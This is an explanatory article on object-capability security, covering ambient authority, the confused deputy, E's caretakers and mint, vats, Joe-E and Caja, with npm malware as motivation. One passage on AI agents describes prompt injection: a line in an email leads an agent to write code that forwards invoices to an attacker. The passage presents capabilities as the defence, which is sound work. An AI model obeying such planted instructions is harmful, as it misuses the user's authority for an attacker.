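# Object-capability languages for running untrusted code: E, Caja, Hardened JavaScript and agent-written programs

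## Untrusted code, ambient authority and capabilities

In an object-capability language, code can affect the world outside itself only through references to objects, and it cannot make up references. Whoever runs a piece of code chooses the references it starts with, and so limits the harm the code can do. A program can therefore run untrusted code, such as a downloaded library or a plug-in, without giving it all of the user's permissions. The idea comes from operating-systems research of the 1960s. The language E is designed around it, Joe-E applies it to a subset of Java, and Caja and Hardened JavaScript apply it to JavaScript. More recently, researchers have used it to limit what programs written by AI models can do.

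### What a text formatter can reach

A programmer might install a text-formatting package from npm, the largest registry of JavaScript code, and call one function that takes a string and returns a tidier one. The function doesn't need any files, but the package runs inside the programmer's process. The operating system normally lets that process open every file the programmer may open, including passwords for cloud services and the SSH keys used to log in to other machines.

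Attackers publish packages of this kind. OSV's *MAL-2026-2911* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes an npm package named terminal-formatter. When installed or imported, it sends local files and the user's command history to an outside server and adds a new SSH key to the list that the machine accepts. Another package, string-formatter-pro, offers only a one-line function that capitalizes text. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-10748* (2026), the function is a decoy for a script that steals cloud credentials during installation. Attackers have also infected legitimate packages. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, describes a worm known as Shai-Hulud that compromised more than 500 packages in September 2025. The worm searched each machine for credentials and used them to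 publish infected versions of other packages. The attacks were continuing in August 2026, when Underhill (2026), in *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*, reported credential-stealing malware in hundreds of packages.

The *authority* of a piece of code is every effect it can cause, directly or through the objects it can reach. Permission covers only direct access. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) illustrates the difference with the Unix password file. Ordinary users have no permission to edit the file, but they can run the passwd command, which edits it for them, so they have the authority to change their own passwords. The command also has permission to delete the file, but it gives users no way to request this, so deletion is outside their authority. The formatter's authority includes reading the SSH keys and sending them over the network.

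*Ambient authority* is power that code has because of who runs it or where it runs, without anyone having granted it explicitly. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes it as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper's example is the Unix call that opens a file, which succeeds or fails without the calling program presenting any credentials. All of the formatter's power over files is ambient, because the programmer never decided to grant it.

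The principle of *least authority* holds that code should receive only the authority its task needs. The formatter needs only one string. Miller and Shapiro make the same point in *Paradigm Regained* with the card game Solitaire, which needs a window, the player's clicks and perhaps one file for saved games. On ordinary systems, though, it could read the player's email and sell it without breaking any rule of the operating system.

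The least authority a program needs depends on how it refers to resources. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that both copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the program cp receives two strings and has to open the files itself, so it needs authority over any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the command shell opens both files and passes the open files to cat. Cat could do this job with access to only those two files, although today it runs with all of the user's authority.

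### The confused deputy

Too much authority causes trouble even when the code isn't malicious. The standard example comes from Norm Hardy, who worked at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers in the 1970s. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy calls it "a nearly true story", with inessential details changed.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory named SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. Later the staff extended the compiler to collect statistics on how customers used the language and store them in (SYSX)STAT. To let it write there, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed a program to write files in its own home directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in (SYSX)BILL. A customer typed (SYSX)BILL as the name of the debugging file, and the compiler asked the operating system to open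 that file for output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had the license, and the debugging text overwrote the billing records.

A *confused deputy* is a program that someone tricks into using its authority on behalf of a person who lacks it. Hardy looked for a check that would have protected the compiler and found none that worked. The compiler could not refuse to write to other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. It could not refuse the SYSX directory, because that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code and some people were entitled to put output there. Refusing the file BILL by name would have left the other sensitive files unprotected.

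An access control list, which records who may do what with each file, does no better. When the request to write (SYSX)BILL arrives, the operating system looks up the caller, which is the compiler, and allows the write if the compiler is on the list. If the staff take the compiler off BILL's list but leave it on STAT's, the billing records are safe, but a customer can still overwrite the statistics by naming (SYSX)STAT as the debugging file. Checking the customer's identity instead breaks the compiler, which has to write STAT on behalf of customers who may not write it themselves. An access list determines only whether the caller may write the file. The problem at Tymshare was that the compiler used the staff's authority to write on a customer's behalf, and a file name doesn't show whose authority a write should use.

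Tymshare first tried a new system call that let a program choose between its own license and its user's authority before opening a file. Some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the system had other access rules unrelated to files. The rules for opening a file had become so complicated that Hardy once needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s to write them down.

With capabilities, the staff would give the compiler direct access to the statistics file, and the customer would give it access to the debugging file instead of the file's name. The compiler would write statistics to the first file and debugging text to the second. A customer without access to BILL could not pass it to the compiler as the debugging file. Unix can already do part of this. In UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy*, a separate launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the open file to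 the compiler.

Miller and colleagues say only that removing ambient authority makes it possible to write deputies that nobody can confuse; a careless programmer can still use the customer's file for the wrong purpose. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk defined a small formal programming language with two sets of rules. Under the access-control rules, the system checks every write against a policy, while under the capability rules, code cannot obtain a reference that the policy forbids it to write through. Both sets of rules prevent code from making writes that its own policy forbids. But the access-control rules gave no defence against confused deputies, while the capability rules stopped attacks in which the attacker explicitly designates the target, as Tymshare's customer did.

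Capabilities did not stop attacks in which the designation is implicit. For example, a deputy might hold references to two files of its own and choose between them according to a number that the customer supplies. The customer then controls which file the deputy writes to without passing a reference. Rajani and colleagues found restrictions under which capabilities prevent every such attack, but judged that these make their language "useless for almost all practical purposes". They propose tracking where each value came from instead.

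### What a capability is

A *capability*, or object capability, is an unforgeable reference that both names an object and permits its holder to use it. An open file does both. The path name (SYSX)BILL only names a file. Anyone can type it, so permission to use the file has to come from somewhere else.

"Capability" has two other common meanings. On Linux, a capability is a privilege flag on a running thread. According to the manual page *capabilities(7)*, Linux splits the powers of the superuser, the all-powerful administrator account, into units that an administrator can switch on or off separately. One unit, CAP_CHOWN, lets a thread change the owner of any file on the system. It doesn't refer to a particular file, and Miller and colleagues point out that such flags form a fixed set that is too coarse for least authority. In writing about AI, a model's capabilities are the things it can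 do, such as write software or find security holes. From here on, "capability" means the unforgeable reference.

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT set out the idea in 1966, for computers that ran many people's programs at once. In their design, every computation has a list of capabilities. Each entry points to an object, such as a segment of memory or an input device, and an entry for memory also records whether the computation may read, write or execute it. A program refers to an object by its position in the list, so it cannot refer to anything not on the list. Their example of untrusted code was a program under test. The debugging system creates a subordinate computation for the program, with its own list, and grants it selected entries. It can weaken an entry before granting it, for example by allowing the program to execute a segment but not read it. The debugging system cannot grant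 access that its own list does not allow.

Several capability operating systems followed, including Hydra, CAP and Hardy's own KeyKOS. Hardy had feared that capabilities would fill most of the storage, but they replaced so many other mechanisms that the systems were usually smaller than comparable ones with access lists. The idea carried over easily to programming languages, because objects in a program also hold references to each other and act by sending messages along them. Miller and Shapiro note that researchers had noticed the resemblance several times by 1973. They trace explicit studies of it to the mid-1990s, including a security kernel that Jonathan Rees based on the lambda calculus, the mathematical theory of functions.

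References can serve as capabilities only if code cannot forge them. A C++ program can turn any integer into a pointer, so withholding a reference to a secret doesn't stop code from guessing the secret's address and reading it. In a memory-safe language such as Java or JavaScript, no operation turns a number into a reference, so code can use an object only if it created the object or got a reference to it from somewhere.

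Memory safety prevents code from forging references, but references are capabilities only if the language also limits how code can obtain them. Java has static variables that any code can reach and change, so two objects can affect each other even if neither was given a reference to the other. Miller and Shapiro exclude Java from the object-capability model for this reason. A text formatter in JavaScript can also get access it was never given. On Node.js, the usual program for running JavaScript outside a browser, it can load the file-system module by name. The object-capability model prevents both problems with rules on how references spread, which E builds into the language.

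### A wall around the process, or rules inside the language

One way to contain code is to restrict the process it runs in. The operating system gives each process its own memory and controls its access to files and the network, so an administrator can limit what the process may do. This works for programs in any language, and it also covers code that escapes the language. The package string-format-kit, described in OSV's *MAL-2026-11108* (2026), steals SSH keys with a chain of shell commands that runs at installation, which no rule about JavaScript references would stop. But process-level restrictions are coarse. Node.js can restrict file access only for the whole process, so a string formatter gets whatever access the program around it needs. Node.js' *Permissions* compares the feature to a seat belt for trusted code and disclaims protection against malicious code. To give the formatter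 less access than its host, the programmer has to move it to a separate process.

The other way is to restrict guest code through the language itself. Host and guest code share one process and one memory, and the language gives the guest only the powers that other code passes to it. The boundary can then surround a single object, so the formatter gets its string while the module next to it in memory gets a file. The drawback is a larger *trusted computing base*, meaning all the software that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. It now includes the part of the language system that enforces the rules on guest code, and a mistake there can give the guest access to everything in the process.

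In exchange, programs can share live objects with little overhead. An editor can pass an open document to a spelling plug-in, which calls the document's methods directly and sees each change as it happens. Across a process boundary, the two would have to copy the document or exchange messages about it. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) describes E's process-like units, called vats. An object can call another object in the same vat and get the answer at once, but it can only send a message to an object in a different vat, and that message waits in a queue. References can cross between vats, and even between machines, so capabilities still work across a process boundary, but only through messages.

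### Code that an AI agent writes

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks for a user with tools such as a mailbox or a file system. Some agents act by writing a short program that calls those tools. The user may trust the company behind the model but still have reason to distrust the program because of *prompt injection*, in which text that the model reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the day's mail, and one message contains a line telling the reader to forward all invoices to an outside address. The model receives both the request and the message as text, so it may write a program that forwards the invoices. The agent is then a confused deputy, using the user's authority on a target the attacker chose. In *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), the security company Semgrep expects agents to multiply such deputies "at superhuman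 rates" and recommends capabilities as the remedy. They would help a good deal with the mail summary, since a program that can read messages but holds no reference to the sending function cannot forward anything. But an agent whose task is to answer the mail needs that function, and the attacker can try to misuse it.

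## The object-capability model and the language E

Withholding the sending function from a program protects the mailbox only if the program has no other way to get the function. The object-capability model lists all the ways a program could get it. Miller set out this list in the thesis *Robust Composition*, basing it on the "locality laws" that Hewitt and Baker wrote for Actors, an earlier message-based model of computation.

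### How an object comes to hold a reference

In this model a program is a graph of objects joined by references. Each object consists of code and a private store of references. It does nothing until it receives a message, and then it can send messages only along references that it already holds or that came with the message. Numbers and text are exempt from this rule because an object can compute them itself. To affect the world outside the program, an object must send a message to a device, one of the few built-in objects that control a disk, a screen or a network.

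Take an editor, a spelling plug-in and a document, each of them an object. The plug-in can come to hold a reference to the document in only four ways:

- Initial conditions: the plug-in already held the reference when the program started.
- Parenthood: the plug-in created the document. At that moment no other object refers to it.
- Endowment: the editor, which holds a reference to the document, creates the plug-in and includes that reference in its starting store.
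- Introduction: all three objects exist, and the editor holds references to the other two. It sends the plug-in a message with the document as an argument, as in `plugin.check(document)`.

For an introduction, the editor needs references to both the document and the plug-in, because it cannot pass anything to a plug-in it has no reference to.

Now add a backup tool that has nothing to do with the editor:

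```
editor ---> plug-in          backup tool ---> SSH keys
editor ---> document         backup tool ---> network
```

No arrow runs between the left side and the right side in either direction. When the editor calls `plugin.check(document)`, a new arrow appears from the plug-in to the document, but both are on the left. No arrow can ever appear from the plug-in to the SSH keys, because there is no way for a first arrow to cross between the sides. None crosses at the start. A new object starts with references that its creator held, and before any arrow crosses, those all lead to the creator's own side. To pass a reference across in a message, the sender would need references to objects on both sides, so an earlier arrow would already have crossed. Miller's phrase for this is "only connectivity begets connectivity".

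Real programs are rarely divided so neatly. A file manager might hold references to both the editor and the backup tool, and the isolation between the two sides then depends on the file manager's code. To check whether the plug-in can reach the keys, a reviewer can concentrate on the few objects that link the two sides.

A language is *capability-safe* if code cannot forge references and if all its power over the outside world comes through references. Every program in such a language obeys the four rules, even if its author wants to break them. The references that a piece of code starts with, and those that other objects might pass to it, therefore set an upper limit on its authority.

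### What the language has to leave out

The model depends on what code cannot do, so a language designer has to exclude forgeable pointers, as in C++, and global variables that code can change, such as Java's static variables. In the diagram above, the plug-in could store a reference in such a variable and the backup tool could read it. Global constants are harmless if nothing reachable from them can change either.

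Libraries with built-in authority are harder to remove, because programs use them constantly. When a program loads new code, that code should receive only the references the program passes in. Miller uses the term "magic names" for names that give loaded code authority that the loading program did not supply. Java nearly meets this requirement. A program that loads a Java class can decide what most of the names in it refer to, but it cannot override certain system classes, some of which carry authority. E's own loader recognises a few magic names, such as `true` and `throw`. They carry no authority, and Miller calls them a mostly harmless flaw that "should be fixed".

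The last item is reflection, the set of features that let a program examine and operate on objects in a general way. Some reflection is safe. For example, E's `E.call` function sends a message whose name the program computes at run time, which gives the program nothing that an ordinary message would not. Reading another object's private variables is unsafe, because if the plug-in could do that to the editor, it could take every reference the editor holds.

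### A revocable forwarder

A plain reference gives its holder full access for as long as the holder keeps it. An editor that wants to lend out a document for one spelling check needs something weaker. David Redell described the solution in 1974. The editor puts another object, a *caretaker*, between the plug-in and the document. This version in E follows Miller and Shapiro, with small changes:

```
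1  def makeCaretaker(var target) {
2      def caretaker {
3          match [verb, args] { E.call(target, verb, args) }
4      }
5      def revoker {
6          to revoke() { target := null }
7      }
8      return [caretaker, revoker]
9  }
```

Line 1 defines a function that takes the object to protect. The word `var` lets later code change `target`; variables in E are otherwise fixed. Lines 2 to 4 create the caretaker, which has no methods of its own. Its `match` clause catches any message and forwards it, with its arguments, to `target`, so the same caretaker code works for every kind of object. Lines 5 to 7 create a second object with a single method, which clears `target`. Only these two objects can access the variable `target`. Line 8 returns both objects to the caller.

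The editor would use it like this:

```
def [lentDocument, revoker] := makeCaretaker(document)
plugin.check(lentDocument)
revoker.revoke()
```

During the check, the plug-in uses `lentDocument` as if it were the document. After the last line runs, any message the plug-in sends to `lentDocument` fails. If the plug-in has passed `lentDocument` to another object, that object loses access too. A caretaker that forwards only the reading methods would give the plug-in read-only access to the document. This is an example of *attenuation*, which means passing on a weaker capability made from a stronger one.

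This caretaker does not control access to objects that the plug-in gets from the document. If a document method returns a paragraph as an object, the plug-in receives it without a caretaker and can keep editing it after the editor revokes access to the document. A *membrane* prevents this by wrapping every reference that crosses the boundary, in either direction, in its own caretaker, with one switch that revokes them all. Text and numbers pass through unwrapped because revocation cannot take back what the plug-in has already read.

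### The mint and the purse

Miller, Morningstar and Frantz (2000), in *Capability-Based Financial Instruments*, wanted to spare programmers from designing a new cryptographic protocol for each new kind of electronic contract. Their best-known example is a currency. A mint issues the money, and purses hold it. Anyone with two purses can move money between them, but no holder of purses can create any. The code below is close to the original:

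```
1   def makeMint(name) {
2       def [sealer, unsealer] := makeBrandPair(name)
3       def mint {
4           to makePurse(var balance :(int >= 0)) {
5               def take(n :(0..balance)) { balance -= n }
6               def purse {
7                   to getBalance() { return balance }
8                   to sprout() { return mint.makePurse(0) }
9                   to getTake() { return sealer.seal(take) }
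10                  to deposit(n :int, source) {
11                      unsealer.unseal(source.getTake())(n)
12                      balance += n
13                  }
14              }
15              return purse
16          }
17      }
18      return mint
19  }
```

Line 2 creates a matched sealer and unsealer. The sealer puts an object into a closed box that only the unsealer can open. This resembles public-key encryption, but the language provides it without cryptography. Only code inside this mint can reach the pair.

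The method on line 4 makes a purse with a starting balance. The condition after the colon is a guard, which E checks whenever a value arrives. Here, the value must be a non-negative whole number. Only someone who holds the mint itself can call this method with an amount of their choice.

Line 5 defines a private function that removes money from the purse. Its guard accepts only amounts between zero and the current balance. Lines 7 and 8 let any holder of the purse read the balance or obtain a new, empty purse in the same currency. Line 9 returns the removal function in a sealed box that can be opened only with the unsealer.

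Lines 10 to 13 do the transfer. The receiving purse gets the source purse's box, opens it, and calls the function inside to remove `n`. It then adds `n` to its own balance.

A thief might write a fake purse whose `getTake` method returns a function that removes nothing. This mint's sealer did not seal that function, so the unsealer raises an error on line 11 and line 12 never runs. A purse from another currency fails in the same way. The guard on line 5 rejects negative amounts and amounts greater than the source contains. A fake purse can run any code inside `getTake`, but that code finishes before any money moves. Every increase on line 12 therefore follows an equal decrease on line 11.

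To pay Bob ten units, Alice creates an empty purse, transfers ten units into it from her own, and sends it to Bob. He shouldn't rely on it yet, since it could be a fake, or Alice could have kept a reference to it and might empty it. He therefore tries to deposit the ten units into a purse he already has, and if the deposit succeeds, he has the money.

This assumes that nothing else runs between the steps of the transfer. If two threads could run this code at the same time, both might check a withdrawal of ten against the same balance of ten. Both would pass the guard, and the two receiving purses would gain twenty in total. The mint would fail even though no object held a reference it shouldn't have.

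### Vats, promises and timing

E comes from Electric Communities, a company that built EC Habitats, a graphical virtual world that ran across mutually untrusted machines. The company's programmers first wrote Original-E, as it is now called, which combined a capability-safe subset of Java with ideas about messages from Joule, an earlier capability language for highly concurrent programs. In 1997 Miller, Dan Bornstein and others created E as its successor. When the company's business plans changed, its board released E as open source.

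E avoids the problem of two threads by dividing objects into vats, each with a single thread and a queue of waiting messages. The thread delivers one message and runs the resulting code to completion before taking the next. Miller calls each run a turn. In E, `purse.deposit(10, source)` is an immediate call, which works only within one vat, while `purse <- deposit(10, source)` queues a message and lets the sender continue without waiting. Code in a vat cannot start a second thread, so no other code in the vat can run between lines 11 and 12 of the mint.

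Vats need no locks, so two pieces of code can never block each other by each holding a lock the other needs. But an object that loops forever freezes every other object in its vat, so a host that needs protection from this has to put the untrusted code in a separate vat. The mint has to keep all its purses in one vat because line 11 makes an immediate call to the source purse. People in the field long used the mint to show why such systems need immediate calls, until Tallon's *Digital cash in an asynchronous environment* presented a version that works entirely with queued messages.

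A queued message returns a *promise*, an object that stands for the answer before the answer exists. The program can send messages to the promise straight away:

```
def receipt := (shop <- getTill()) <- accept(purse)
```

If the shop is on a distant machine, the program sends both messages together. The second waits on that machine until the till is available, which saves a trip across the network. If the first request fails, the promise breaks and passes the error on to everything that depends on it. A program can still get stuck if a promise depends on its own result. Miller knew of only two such bugs in many years of work by perhaps 60 programmers on two large systems in E and similar languages.

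Miller's thesis treats access control and concurrency control as one problem because both govern how objects can affect one another, the first by limiting who can cause an effect and the second by limiting when. In one example, a bank account notifies a finance program and a spreadsheet whenever its balance changes. The finance program deposits $1,000 if the balance drops below $4,000. Someone withdraws $100 from a balance of $4,000. If the account uses ordinary calls, it notifies the finance program first, which immediately makes its deposit. The deposit triggers a second round of notifications, so both listeners receive $4,900 before the first round resumes and sends $3,900 to the spreadsheet. The spreadsheet then shows the wrong balance, even though the program has one thread and no one acted maliciously. If the account uses `<-` instead, it queues every message about $3,900 before either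 listener reacts, and the spreadsheet ends on $4,900.

The object that announces the balance also has a method for setting it, so a listener such as the finance program could announce a false figure. Miller splits the object in two and gives listeners only the part that lets them read the balance.

In other cases, the order in which messages arrive affects how much authority someone has. Suppose Alice sends an account a message that sets a spending limit and then gives Bob a reference to the account. If Bob's withdrawal arrives before her message, he has more authority than she meant to give him. The usual rule, first in, first out, doesn't prevent this, because it orders only the messages of a single sender. The next stronger rule in common use would prevent it, but machines that distrust each other cannot enforce it. E uses a rule between these two in strength, under which the reference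 Alice passes to Bob delivers his messages only after those she had already sent on it.

### Revocation, confinement and secrecy levels

Several well-known papers had argued that capability systems cannot revoke access, stop an untrusted program from leaking data, or enforce military secrecy rules. Miller and various co-authors answered all three claims.

Chander, Dean and Mitchell wrote in 2001 that revocation is "infeasible" in systems where capabilities are unforgeable references. Miller and colleagues accept that once an object holds a capability, nobody else can remove it. But Redell's caretaker, a forwarder, can still end the access. The plug-in keeps its reference to the caretaker, but the caretaker stops forwarding its requests. Long chains of forwarders could slow a system down, so the capability operating systems KeyKOS and EROS cached the results of following them.

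The objection still holds in part, because the editor has to create the caretaker before it lends the document. If it hands over the document itself, it can't revoke the plug-in's access later. Miller and Shapiro defend this limit by arguing that taking away rights an object already has would violate that object's security. An administrator dealing with a break-in might disagree. In 1984 Karger and Herbert proposed giving such an administrator a list of everyone with access to a compromised object. In a capability system, the list would include the caretaker but not the plug-in that uses it. Miller and Shapiro take this as proof that lists of direct permissions are misleading, which is fair, but the administrator still has to read the intermediaries' code to learn who can reach the object.

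Revocation is also less certain over a network, where the message that cancels access may never arrive. Miller's remedy is a switch that cuts off the borrower's access when the switch loses contact with its owner, so access continues for at most the length of a timeout after contact is lost. Hardware designers have since made revocation part of their designs. In *Capstone* (2023), a capability design for memory, a program with exclusive access to a region can lend it to another program and take it back at any time.

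*Confinement* means keeping untrusted code from effects or communication beyond what its references allow. In 1988 Karger wrote that capability systems have "a fundamental inability" to achieve it. Wallach and colleagues later warned that two programs able to exchange references can share their capabilities without the system authorizing it. Miller and colleagues reply that the programs first need a way to exchange references. By the rule of introduction, an object can pass something to the plug-in only if it holds a reference to the plug-in.

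In their larger example, Max has written a calculator to sell and wants to keep its code secret, while his customer, Cassie, wants to enter financial data without any of it reaching him. A running calculator might already hold a reference to Max, so he gives her a factory instead, an object that contains his code and no capabilities. Cassie checks that the factory carries a stamp that only a factory-maker they both trust can apply, then has it create a calculator with references she chooses. The calculator starts with no path to Max and can gain one only if Cassie supplies it. KeyKOS used factories of this kind, and Karger's own thesis acknowledged that they achieved confinement.

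The *-properties are secrecy rules that let information flow from lower clearance levels to higher ones but never back down. Boebert argued in 1984 that an unmodified capability machine could not enforce them. In his example, a low-level program can write to a low-level segment of memory, and a high-level program can read that segment. The low-level program stores its capability to write to the segment in the segment itself. The high-level program reads that capability and can then use it to write secrets where the low-level program can read them.

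The attack works only if capabilities can travel wherever data can, and most capability systems keep the two apart. In E, a few lines make a one-way channel:

```
var slot :int := 0
def writeUp(n) { slot := n }
def readDown() { return slot }
```

The low-level program receives only `writeUp`, and the high-level program receives only `readDown`. The guard on `slot` rejects anything that isn't a whole number, so no capability gets through. Shapiro and Weber had already proved confinement for EROS. In 2003, Boebert described the original paper as "no more than an offhand remark".

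Miller and colleagues trace the objections to people picturing capabilities as keys. A person can copy a key for anyone, and a key cannot forward requests to another object as a caretaker does. The objections are correct for systems that work this way, such as the Amoeba operating system. Amoeba represented capabilities as numbers too large to guess, so any program that could send a number could send a capability.

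E does the same between machines. Miller concludes that where machines don't trust each other, any channel that carries bits can carry permissions, and that neither capabilities nor any other method can stop Boebert's attack between such machines. Cassie likewise cannot check what a calculator on Max's machine is connected to. The replies on confinement and secrecy therefore hold only within one machine, or among machines that everyone involved trusts. They also cover only messages sent along references. Miller and Shapiro exclude covert channels, as when one program signals to another by varying how much processor time it uses, so anyone who runs untrusted code next to secrets still has to worry about those.

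The replies did not persuade everyone. On a cryptography mailing list in 2015, Jerry Leichter complained that Miller and colleagues answer each objection with a new extension to the model. That seems unfair to the caretaker, which is ordinary code and needs only what Dennis and Van Horn's 1966 design already had. Peter Gutmann objected on the same list that Miller and colleagues choose their examples carefully and propose solutions that may not work in practice. This is harder to dismiss, because their evidence consists mostly of short programs and a handful of specialist systems. Lecture slides from Purdue University raise the more everyday problem of sharing a file with another user. The owner can simply add a name to an access list, but with capabilities the owner first needs some way to reach the other person.

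### What E asked of programmers

To get these guarantees, programmers had to learn a new language and give up most of their existing code. E ran on the Java virtual machine and could call Java classes, but ordinary Java libraries rely on ambient authority. Someone had to review each library and hide the dangerous parts before E programs could safely use it, so there was little usable library code.

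E programmers also have to pass capabilities explicitly. In Java, a function six calls deep can open a log file by name. In E, the main program receives the file, and every function in between has to accept it and pass it on, even if it never writes to the log. If a programmer later adds logging to a low-level function, its callers have to change too. Giving an object the file once, when the object is created, saves some of this work. The extra parameters do help readers see what each part of the program can access.

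Vats restrict how programmers can write code. For example, a recursive parser cannot pause partway to wait for more input from the network, because that would block the whole vat. The programmer has to restructure the parser or give it a separate vat.

Few programmers adopted E. Miller counted about 60 in 2006, including users of similar languages, and E's best-known programs, the CapDesk desktop and the DarpaBrowser, were demonstrations. Its ideas spread further than the language did. Twisted, a Python library for network programs, adopted E's event loops and promises. Miller reports that more than 50 applications used the library, though it protects only whole processes from each other. Oz-E and Emily applied the object-capability rules to the languages Oz and OCaml. Joe-E kept Java's syntax and tools and removed the parts of the language that break the model. The mint survives in Goblins,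 a current programming system. Spritely Institute's *Simple Mint* describes its purses, which still have `sprout` and `deposit` methods.

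## Capability-safe subsets of existing languages: Joe-E and Caja

Joe-E and Caja were attempts to get E's guarantees without a new language. Each starts from a popular, memory-safe language and removes the features that break capability safety. Joe-E does this for Java with a checker that rejects any program using a forbidden feature and leaves all others unchanged. A checker can determine much less about a JavaScript program before it runs, so Caja also rewrites the program to add runtime checks.

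### What Joe-E takes out of Java

Mettler, Wagner and Close (2010) made Joe-E a subset of Java rather than an extension because Java debuggers and editors cannot handle new syntax. Every Joe-E program is an ordinary Java program that the standard compiler accepts. The Joe-E verifier, a plug-in for the Eclipse editor, marks violations the same way as compiler errors. It checks one file at a time, using rules simple enough that programmers can predict the result.

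The benefit shows up when someone reviews code for security. This class, slightly shortened from the original, keeps a log:

```
public final class Log {
    private final StringBuilder content = new StringBuilder();
    public void write(String s) { content.append(s); }
}
```

Anyone who holds a `Log` should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. Ordinary Java doesn't guarantee this, because code can use reflection to switch off the protection on the private field `content`. A reviewer would have to read the whole application to be sure that no code does this. If the rest of the application is written in Joe-E, the reviewer only has to read the few lines of `Log`.

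The verifier enforces the following rules:

| Joe-E rule | What Java code could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| No native methods | Run machine code that ignores Java's memory safety |
| Static fields must be constant and immutable | Pass references through a variable that all code can reach |
| Only approved library methods | Open any file by name |
| No reflection on private fields | Take references out of another object |
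| No `finalize()` methods | Get hold of an object whose constructor failed |
| Exceptions must be immutable | Carry a capability to a caller that should not have it |
| No catching of errors, no `finally` | Keep running after memory runs out, with objects half updated |

Some of these rules close gaps that few Java programmers would think of. Suppose a class represents odd numbers, and its constructor throws an exception when given an even one. An attacker writes a subclass that passes zero to the constructor. Construction fails, but Java runs the object's `finalize` method before freeing its memory. The attacker's `finalize` stores a reference to the object, so the attacker keeps an instance of the class with the value zero.

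Exceptions can leak capabilities in a similar way. Suppose Alice calls Bob, who passes Chuck a capability that Alice lacks. Chuck's code then throws an exception that contains the capability. If Bob doesn't catch the exception, it propagates to Alice, who can extract the capability even though nothing in Bob's code shows that this can happen.

Joe-E bans catching errors because a caller could otherwise use up memory on purpose, make an object fail halfway through an update, and then exploit the half-updated object. Joe-E also bans Java's `finally` keyword, because it runs code after an error. Programmers normally use `finally` to close files, and in Joe-E they need a slightly longer pattern. Mettler and colleagues came to prefer this pattern, because an exception raised in a `finally` block can hide the original one.

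### Taming the Java library

A Joe-E program would still have all of the user's authority over files if it could call Java's whole library. Joe-E prevents this by *taming* the library, which means hiding or wrapping the parts that would give code undeclared authority. Its designers reviewed part of the library method by method, and the verifier rejects any use of a method they did not approve.

Joe-E hides parts of Java's `File` class. One is a constructor that takes a path as text and returns an object that can read, write or delete the file with that name. Joe-E hides it because it gives programs ambient authority. Another is the method `getParentFile()`, which returns the directory that contains a file. A program could call it repeatedly to climb from any file to the root of the disk.

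Another constructor, `File(dir, child)`, opens a named file inside a directory the program already holds. This is a useful form of attenuation, because a program with access to a large directory can pass on a single file. But if `dir` is null, Java treats `child` as a path from the root, and the caller can open anything. Joe-E hides the constructor and provides a wrapper that checks that `dir` is not null. After these changes, a `File` object gives access to one file, or to one directory and its contents.

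This work depends on people noticing every such quirk. Security reviewers of the DarpaBrowser, one of E's demonstration programs, found that E's own list of approved methods included several that broke capability rules. Mettler and colleagues approved only methods they were sure of, but they accept that they may have made similar mistakes, and call taming "a substantial weakness in our approach". Their caution also left programmers with only a small part of the library. A team can approve more classes for its own use, but each needs the same careful review.

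### Immutability in types

In E, a program generally has to check at runtime whether an object it receives can change. Joe-E lets programmers declare a class `Immutable`. The verifier then requires every field to be constant and to hold either a simple value, such as a number, or another immutable object. An immutable object therefore gives its holder only data.

Mettler and colleagues show what this adds with an image viewer that accepts plug-ins for new file formats. A plug-in has to implement this interface:

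```
public interface Decoder extends Immutable {
    byte[][][] decode(byte[] imagedata);
}
```

The method takes an array of bytes and returns the pixels. The array carries no capabilities, so the plug-in can't open files or use the network. Because the plug-in is immutable, it can't keep data between calls, so even a malicious one can't leak details of a confidential picture into the next picture. The worst it can do through this interface is return the wrong pixels or never finish, since Joe-E doesn't limit processor time or memory. A reviewer can establish all this from the interface without reading the plug-in.

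Immutable types also prevent a common Java bug. A class might keep a list of trusted signers in a private array and return that array to callers, who can then change its contents because Java arrays are always mutable. Joe-E supplies an immutable array type, so the class can share its list without copying it.

### What the designers of Joe-E built with it

Most of the evidence that people can work under these rules comes from two programs. One is an HTML parser, originally more than 10,000 lines of Java, which the team ported to Joe-E. The ported version always gives the same output for the same input and has no side effects. The other is Waterken, a server that uses a single Java process to run web applications from authors who don't trust each other. It consists of about 13,000 lines of Joe-E and 4,000 lines of ordinary Java.

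The Waterken server divides objects into vats, as E does. After each message, it saves every change in the vat, or none if something goes wrong. Missing a change could create money. If the server saved the purse that received ten units but not the purse that paid them, both would hold the ten units after a restart. The server can find every change because Joe-E applications can't keep state in static variables. Joe-E also keeps applications from reading unpredictable inputs, so the same saved state always produces the same web page, and the server can determine when an old copy is safe to reuse.

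Nearly a quarter of Waterken is still unrestricted Java. That part belongs to the trusted computing base, and reviewers have to check it as carefully as they would any Java program. The same applies to the existing code when a company adds Joe-E plug-ins to a Java application.

Mettler and colleagues write that the restrictions caused them no serious problems, but they designed the restrictions themselves. They did not measure how long porting took or test the language on other programmers, whom they expect to need training in capability design. They also say that Joe-E is for new code and that most existing Java would fail the verifier. Programmers who move to Joe-E therefore still lose most existing Java code.

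### Why JavaScript was harder to confine

Google began Caja in 2007, when many website owners wanted to include small programs, known as gadgets, by outside developers. *Google Caja*, an account by a member of the team, traces the project to Mike Samuel's prototype for adding extensions to Google Calendar. Miller, who had joined Google, also worked on Caja.

A script on a web page can do whatever the page can do. If a webmail site let messages contain scripts, a script could delete the user's inbox when the message was opened. Most sites therefore removed all scripts from outside content. *Caja* (Miller, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) criticises this filtering because it also removes the content's interactive features. A site could instead put the content in an *iframe*, a separate page nested inside the main page, but this isolated the content from the page around it. Caja was meant to let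 outside scripts run in the main page and exchange objects with it.

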